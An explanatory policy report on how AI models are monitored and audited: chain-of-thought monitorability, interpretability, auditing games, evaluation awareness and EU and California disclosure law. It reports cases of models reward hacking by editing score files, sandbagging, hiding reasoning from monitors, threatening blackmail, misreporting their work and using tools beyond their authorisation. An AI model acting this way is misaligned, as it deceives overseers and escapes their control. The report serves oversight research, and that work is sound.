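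There are two reasons to expect this. The first is the design of the transformer, which underlies nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes information through a fixed series of layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it out as text and reads that text back. On a problem with enough successive steps, the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory. The second reason is that models learn from human writing and tend to reason in readable prose even when they could solve the problem without it.

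Neither reason applies in every case. A harmful act may need little reasoning, and a model may write down the harmless part of its reasoning and compute the rest internally. The loan model could add 0.4 points for a familiar product name without any working memory. Korbak and colleagues accept that a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of good behaviour in such cases, and they recommend monitoring as an additional safeguard.

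How much a model's written reasoning reveals also depends on how the developer trains the model. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards correct final answers and leaves the reasoning alone. Suppose a programming model writes "I'll return the values the checks expect" and then does so instead of solving the problem. A developer who sees this might penalise any reasoning that contains such a plan. The model can then avoid the penalty either by writing honest programs or by cheating without writing the plan down. Training may produce either result, and if the model still cheats, the developer can no longer find the plan in its reasoning.

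Training the answers to look agreeable may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters usually produce both. Avoiding direct pressure on the reasoning does not guarantee that it will be informative. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for following hints to wrong answers, the reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. According to Exame, the models often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead.

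Korbak and colleagues do not want a blanket ban on training the reasoning, because such training might also make models behave better. They ask developers to measure what is lost and publish the results.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published such a measurement with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details.

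In the main tests, OpenAI gives Astra a task and then asks a second model, called the monitor, a specific question about Astra's conduct, such as whether it cheated on a programming problem. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

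When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Astra tends to write less reasoning, and sometimes writes none. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, but not on every test. On one set of health questions, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the influence, much as in the hint experiments. Yet Astra's final answers on that set cited the influence more often than its predecessor's did. Across the tests, the monitor did better on Astra when it saw only actions and outputs.

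OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as writing it all in lower case. It regards such control as a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to disguise it. In March 2026 the company published a reassuring finding titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But six months later it reported much greater control in Astra. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

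The company is fairly confident that it did not cause the change by grading the reasoning directly. It found that Astra's control increased along with what the model can do without writing any reasoning, but it is still investigating the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, links stronger unwritten reasoning to better initial training and some architecture changes, and greater control to reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own tests in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

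OpenAI reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor in its tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says it identified misalignment in these tasks by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating material, part of the drop may reflect misconduct that the monitor missed. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because the flagged conduct included visible actions, such as bypassing access controls.

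Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers more than once and so allow more computation between written words. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no readable reasoning was left, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

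More reasoning text does not always help a monitor either. Exame describes a simulated security test in which the UK institute had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications for actions it would otherwise have flagged. A loan officer reading a well-written chain of thought could make the same mistake.

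### Reading words the model has not written

If the written reasoning is incomplete, an examiner with white-box access can look for the missing part inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a method for this. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the paper.

For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers find the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They then check which of these patterns are active while the model works. This produces a list of words at each stage of the computation, whether or not the model ever writes them.

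The researchers changed the patterns to test whether they influence answers. They gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the pattern for "spider" became active before the model answered 8. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. This is stronger evidence than a hint experiment can give about written reasoning, because it shows that an unwritten intermediate step helped determine the answer.

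The method has also detected conduct that a disclosure rule might target. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active while it wrote the false figures. In a staged test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything, and it behaved well. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, it sometimes threatened blackmail. If a developer had published only the original result, the report would have been accurate but would have given readers too favourable an impression of the model.

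A list of active words, however, would be a worse explanation for a borrower than a chain of thought. "Manipulation" might be active because the model is manipulating something or because it is reading about manipulation, and somebody has to work out which. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic says it captures the relevant activity only approximately. Most of the model's processing lies outside these patterns, so an automatic preference for a brand name might never appear among them.

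Checking a company's readings also requires the model's parameters. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public. An agency with only black-box access to the company's loan model could not do the same.

### The raw text and the summary

A developer must also decide whether to show users the raw chain of thought, a summary of it or nothing. This decision is separate from faithfulness, because a summary can leave out something the model wrote.

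Suppose the loan model's raw reasoning includes the sentence "The applicant uses our accounting software, so her figures are probably reliable." The summary given to the borrower reads, "The system considered the quality of the applicant's financial records." This summary is defensible, but it omits the only evidence that the model favored her for using the vendor's software. A law requiring the vendor to show the raw text would reveal that preference, but not one that was missing from the text.

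A model's final answer is a poor substitute for its reasoning. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, because he had asked the models to select one option, and an answer consisting of a letter and a line of explanation has little room to mention a hint. Either way, a user who sees only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

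There is a respectable argument for keeping the raw reasoning from users. Korbak and colleagues warn that publishing it could push developers to train it to look safe, to avoid legal claims and embarrassment, which would destroy its value to monitors. They don't recommend for or against publication. A company also has a reason to hide reasoning that would embarrass it by showing a real fault, and an outsider can't tell which motive the company has. Giving examiners confidential access would avoid most of the publicity and still let someone outside the company compare the summary with the original.

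### What the law asks for

None of the provisions discussed so far expressly requires a company to keep a model's raw reasoning or show it to anyone. Article 86 of the AI Act does not mention it, and Article 12 leaves open whether a high-risk system's event logs must include it. A vendor could supply the summary of steps specified in the GSA clause without disclosing the raw reasoning.

The GDPR might give borrowers indirect access to a model's reasoning. If a lender stores reasoning about an identifiable borrower, that text probably contains her personal data, and she could ask for a copy under her right of access. The lender could claim trade secrecy, as D&B did. If the lender deleted the text once the model had answered, she could not get a copy.

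Handing over the raw chain of thought might not satisfy the duty to explain either, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. In Young's experiment, the typical chain of thought for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 tokens for MiniMax-M2.5 to 3,818, or several pages, for OLMo-3-7B-Think. The company would still have to write a proper explanation and check it by some means other than the model's own text, such as changing the inputs and running the model again.

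The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to a rule on raw reasoning. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, signatories must give qualified external evaluators adequate access to their models, and access to chains of thought is one of the examples. Signatories are exempt if the model is proven to be as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signing is voluntary, and the code's drafters, in a statement on the institute's website, call the code a tool for complying with the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so a company that sells CV-ranking or credit software would normally fall outside it.

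Evaluators get the access that the developer agrees to provide. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it could not compare the two models' results in the same way. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

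## Auditors search models for hidden objectives

Nobody could say how much Apollo Research missed in its three days with GPT-6 Astra, because there is no list of the model's hidden tendencies to check Apollo's findings against. Researchers avoid this problem by training a hidden tendency into a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. These exercises, called auditing games, show what auditors can find with a given kind of access.

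### The Anthropic game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and not reveal it. Separate teams then audited the model without knowing the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the game as a test of the assumption that existing audit techniques can detect misalignment (aims that the developer did not intend).

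The audited model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which are AI systems that score a language model's answers during training so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. Some of these flaws favour habits that no user wants, such as recommending bottled water too often. To win, a team had to identify the objective behind these habits, not just notice one of them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed could only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast it with a successful team that had the model's weights and training data. The auditors' techniques included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's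 internal activity. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that directly questioning the model had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

DeepMind attributes the successes largely to the training data. The game alone cannot confirm this, because the losing team had neither the data nor the model's internals. Only one team lost, so skill or luck may also have contributed.

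Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play the same game many times from a fresh start. The agent used chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability and a search of the training data were both key to finding the objective. These rates may be too favourable, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

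### False alarms in the sandbagging games

The Anthropic game included no harmless models, so it could not show how often auditors would wrongly flag one. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included some in a later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They gave a team of auditors five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they scored lower on certain tests than they could have. The builders could restore the full scores with a special input, so they knew these two models had the ability. They had also given some of the models odd habits to mislead the auditors.

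In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read test transcripts and examine internal activity, but they could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train them. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
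| Oak | Underperformed on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors probably exaggerated some of these figures, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one. Even so, their first-phase verdict was right only for Oak. They wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was a padded copy of a small model that the auditors already had for comparison and knew to be harmless. Because the padding made Yew look larger, they expected it to perform better and found its mistakes suspicious.

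Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model, so reading transcripts did not help. The auditors also used probes, small classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes flagged Cedar, but the auditors gave this result little weight because they were unsure what the probes had learned to detect, and Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. Access to the internals had supplied the right evidence, but the auditors had no good way to tell it from a false alarm.

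In the second phase, the auditors trained models on a single correct answer to a test question. One example should teach a weak model little, but it may bring out an ability that a model already has. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests. The auditors ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points. The method also raised the score of Baobab, a harmless model, by 10 points on a science test, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

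Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can prove it occurred. The advice suits a disclosure rule about dangerous capabilities, because a regulator who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score after training and doesn't need to know why the first score was low. The method requires correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

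### A benchmark of 56 models

AuditBench contains 56 language models, which gives a better estimate of how often audits succeed than a handful would. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, which it does not disclose when asked. Some always flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An AI agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ends every run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess is right.

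With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many fragments of plain text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. A similar tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2%, and another that supplied the first words of the model's reply reached 51.6%. None of these tools needs access to the model's internals, but a normal chat window doesn't offer them. "Black-box access" can mean access with or without such tools, so a law that used the phrase would have to define it.

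Tools that read or alter internal activity did less well. One was meant to make a model more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Other internal tools helped in some cases. The agent found a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when a tool listed concepts active inside the model. Two of the black-box tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

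How the researchers trained the models affected the agent's success at least as much as which tools it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so these rates cannot predict the success of a real audit. The rates also do not measure false alarms on harmless models, because every model in the set has a planted behaviour.

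Researchers have since improved the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a better version of the honesty tool. On half of the benchmark, it found about 83% to 91% of behaviours, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. But the best black-box tool had already reached 83% to 87% on the same models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it has learned. The add-on reached 59% across the benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best method in that test and 44% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Its lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool.

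Some of the planted behaviours may be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's smaller models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an untrained model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who fails on the other six may fail because the behaviour is barely present.

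### Narrow loyalties and open sabotage

Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to secretly favour one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. In those circumstances, the models favoured the politician about 70% of the time. Auditors using five black-box techniques detected nothing until they knew who the politician was, even when they already knew the circumstances. Once they had the name, direct questioning worked in 10% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model.

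An automated auditor that had both the name and the circumstances raised false alarms. It drew out the behaviour in 40% of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but got similar-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the untrained version. A search of the training data did find the examples that had produced the loyalty, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

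Sabotage was much easier to find in models that had not been trained to conceal it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then reviewed the results, as they do in Anthropic's real audits, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

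The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but its summary of thousands of transcripts left this evidence out. The human found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for bad behaviour. A regulator who received only the summary would have missed two of the models, although the developer's files contained the evidence.

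### What each level of access revealed

The games used different models and rules, so the percentages in this table are not directly comparable.

| Access | What it lets auditors do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ask questions and read replies | 35.5% of runs on AuditBench |
| Control of the text format | Supply the start of a reply or drop the chat format | Up to 58.0% on AuditBench; 0% for the narrow loyalty until auditors knew the politician |
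| Internal activity | Read or alter the model's intermediate calculations | Up to 44% on AuditBench with earlier tools; one of five sandbagging verdicts right, with three false alarms |
| Permission to train the model | Bring out abilities or reports that ordinary questions do not | 59% on AuditBench; two of five sandbagging verdicts right, with two false alarms |
| Training data | Search for what the model learned from | Success for three human teams in the Anthropic game and 13% to 42% for the AI agent; examples of the narrow loyalty found |

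No auditor on AuditBench had access to the training data, which may be why black-box tools performed so well there. In Anthropic's auditing game, the team that had access to neither the training data nor the model's internals failed to find the hidden objective.

The access an auditor needs also depends on what they want to know. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors gain from more access, more queries and more computing power in three tasks. When auditors estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, queries and computing power helped more than access to internals. An authority could therefore learn a good deal about how Elena's ranking compares with those of other applicants without access to the model's internals.

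Access was decisive in a task where the developer might cheat by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models. When detectors were used to catch lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first step beyond outputs into the internal layers. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training data.

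### From planted behaviour to ordinary training

Planted behaviour may make audits look more effective than they are. Auditors in most of these games know there is something to find, so they keep looking after an inspector who didn't know that would have stopped. Their data searches also work partly because someone put the evidence there. The vendor's loan model learned its preference from customer success stories, which a search for the product's name would probably find. If a model instead learns to cheat because its training rewards cheating, there may be no document that describes the behaviour.

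Planting a behaviour can also leave its own traces. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a tendency that develops throughout training may be more spread out. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would also help them find natural ones.

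Real hidden objectives may be much rarer than planted ones, which would make audit findings less reliable. Suppose an audit catches 60% of models with a hidden objective and wrongly flags 10% of those without one. If 50 of 100 models have a hidden objective, the audit correctly flags 30 models and wrongly flags 5. If only two have one, it correctly flags about one and wrongly flags about ten. In the second case, a clean result would lower the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 2% to about 0.9%, which is useful but doesn't prove that the model has none.

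The games may also make audits look worse than they are, because the builders wanted to defeat the auditors, whereas nobody designs an accidental fault to escape detection. Taylor and colleagues say that sandbagging they trained in directly may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. A real model might have to reason about when to underperform, and might do so in a readable chain of thought, though the chain of thought has become less informative in Astra.

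Developers also have more information, time and resources than most of the auditors had. They know how they trained the model, can compare it with earlier versions and can return to a suspicious result for weeks. In the sandbagging game, 80 more hours might have been enough to catch Oak. AuditBench used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as its investigator and stopped each investigation after 25,000 tokens. An outside inspector has the developer's advantages only if the developer or the law provides them.

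Audits of real models have found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its automated auditor detected several behaviours that the company later described in the Claude 4 system card, including a "spiritual bliss" state that conversations tended to drift into. This shows that the methods work outside auditing games, but without a known set of behaviours to check the results against, auditors can't tell what they missed.

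### Tests that a model recognises

All these tests of behaviour assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. In the earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail, but only after researchers had suppressed its internal signs of being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 conversations from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model tested did best. Claude Opus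 4.6 scored highest overall, and newer Claude models have since been released.

This is evidence that models can recognise a test when asked, but they may still never consider the question while they work. Some models do raise it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures are only a minimum for how often the model recognised a test, because it may have done so without mentioning it.

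Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Knecht's finding is reassuring about the models in that study, but Hua's experiment shows that the problem can occur and that outsiders need access to a model's internals to apply this remedy.

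According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. Requiring the developer to publish its test results would not have solved the evaluator's problem, because the results were in doubt.

Auditors can make their tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real material, as the lending agency could with its past applications. For agents that write code or run systems, that material is records of actual use, which the developer or its customers hold. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on real internal work, but acknowledge that they did not test saboteurs that could recognise an audit and behave well until it ended.

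### Access that a law would have to grant

Inspectors would have the same access as the winning teams in the Anthropic game only if the law let them search the training data and examine the model's internal activity. The other experiments suggest that inspectors should also be able to control the exact text that enters the model and train a copy of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes similar proposals. It treats generous black-box access as the minimum and says that greater assurance will probably require access to output probabilities, weights and internal activity, or permission to modify the model.

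Companies object that such access could expose trade secrets and users' personal data. Under the same proposal, auditors would work in secure environments where they could run tests but not remove valuable material. A company could also cite AuditBench to argue that good black-box tools make internal access unnecessary. That argument is reasonable for behaviours that show up often in ordinary answers, but weak for the narrow loyalty, which black-box auditors detected only once they knew the politician's name, and for cases where the developer might tamper with the answers.

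By this standard, the federal agency with black-box access to its loan model is in nearly the same position as the losing team. A European authority that inspects a high-risk system is better placed, because Article 74 of the AI Act gives it access to the training and testing datasets. Article 92 provides a separate power to evaluate general-purpose models.

Inspectors would also need time and the skill to use what they receive. The sandbagging auditors had the weights of all five models and 240 person-hours, and they still reached three wrong verdicts. Inspectors would also need the developer's records of what it rewarded during training, because a behaviour that those rewards produced may not appear in any of the training text. The developer would have to keep the records and the data for as long as the model is in use, since the first sign of a hidden behaviour may come long after training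 ends.

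## Two OpenAI models, one released and one shelved

OpenAI planned to release a language model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it at the end of September. A few weeks earlier, it had released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, with a long system card. Disclosing GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was simpler than an auditing game, in which people search for a tendency that nobody has described to them, because OpenAI had already found the faults and only had to report them.

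Most public information about the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the model used external tools and services without asking for permission.

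Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it described its work to users. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that the scope problem came from a trade-off. The model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, but it also kept going when it should have asked. None of the three articles gives a failure rate, so a reader cannot tell whether deception rose from 1% of tests to 2% or to 20%.

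### The EU's technical file

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to inform three audiences. The fullest account is the technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date and give to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists its minimum contents, such as the model's architecture, training process, data and computing power. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the provider's evaluations and their results, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

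Companies that build products on the model receive less information. They must get enough to understand its capabilities and limits, but Annex XII mainly lists technical facts such as input formats, licence terms and how to integrate the model, and does not include evaluation results. If the company behind Elena's CV-ranking software built its next version on Astra, Article 53 would not expressly entitle it to the deception tests. The public gets a summary of the training content.

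Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties could have required OpenAI to run tests like those that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. But they apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which OpenAI never did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point.

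The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 may offer a way round this, because they treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as part of a single model's life cycle. If OpenAI built both Astra models from the same run, as their names suggest, the tests of the later version might belong in the technical file of a model already on sale. Engadget reports that OpenAI will reuse the shelved model's base for later GPT-6 models, so the results could also matter to the file of a future release. But a general duty to keep a file up to date is a weak basis for demanding the results of every abandoned version.

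### The Model Report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models has more detailed rules for companies that sign it. OpenAI is on the Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under the safety chapter, a company must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. In it, the company describes the model's capabilities and tendencies, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and supplies its evaluation results and any reports from outside evaluators.

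The Code covers deception directly. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model, and must consider, among other tendencies, whether the model uses its capabilities to manipulate or deceive. It must also test in ways that minimise the risk of the model deceiving its testers, and the Code cites sandbagging as an example of such deception. Evaluation awareness arguably falls under the same rule, because it can distort results in the same way.

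The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This lets the AI Office see what a failure looks like if failures are common. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. A random sample of five runs would have less than a 1% chance of including one of those 17. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would help if the office already knew that something was wrong.

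The AI Office receives the report in confidence. The Code requires companies to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

OpenAI did not have to submit a Model Report for GPT-6.1 Astra. But the Code requires signatories to assess risks during development, so OpenAI had to look for problems before it decided whether to release the model. It must also tell the AI Office how it organises such decisions. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and describe the arrangement in a safety framework. The Commission could learn from that framework who had the authority to stop a release, but not what those people had read about GPT-6.1 Astra.

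### Questions from Brussels

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, who can obtain access to the model and its source code. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

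These powers took effect for model providers on 2 August 2026, and the Commission first used them later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office called each of these a "simple request" but asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

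OpenAI and Anthropic attracted particular attention after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. On 6 November the Commission sent them further questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the questions covered how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices.

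The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). OpenAI had reported in its system card that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, so its own disclosure had put at least one subject on the public record for a regulator to pursue. The reported questions do not mention the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

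Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still did not have complete information. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that officials had sometimes learned of cases from the press, and that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. She described information requests as the first step and formal investigations as a possible next step.

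The Commission may meet resistance if it asks about unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. According to Arab48's summary, Virkkunen holds that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A company that rejects this view for a model that attacked someone else's servers would have an even stronger case for rejecting it for a model that it tested and shelved.

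Even a successful request gets the Commission only the company's account. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and several researchers and politicians object that the most demanding EU duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about evaluation results. Article 92 already provides the legal power to verify such claims for a model on the market.

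### What California requires at release

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must do so by helping with certain weapons, by carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

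The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. This is useful in a case like GPT-6.1 Astra because readers can see which tests the company promises to run before its own staff use a model extensively. But a framework describes the procedure in advance, so readers can't learn from it how the next model performed on those tests.

Results appear in the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. SB 53 defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI could therefore have sent GPT-6.1 Astra to ten outside laboratories for testing without having to publish the report.

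The basic contents are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. A company might write that it had assessed its model for cyber risk, found that the model passed its highest threshold, consulted two outside organisations and added safeguards. The state's attorney general, and eventually a court, would decide whether those four statements were enough.

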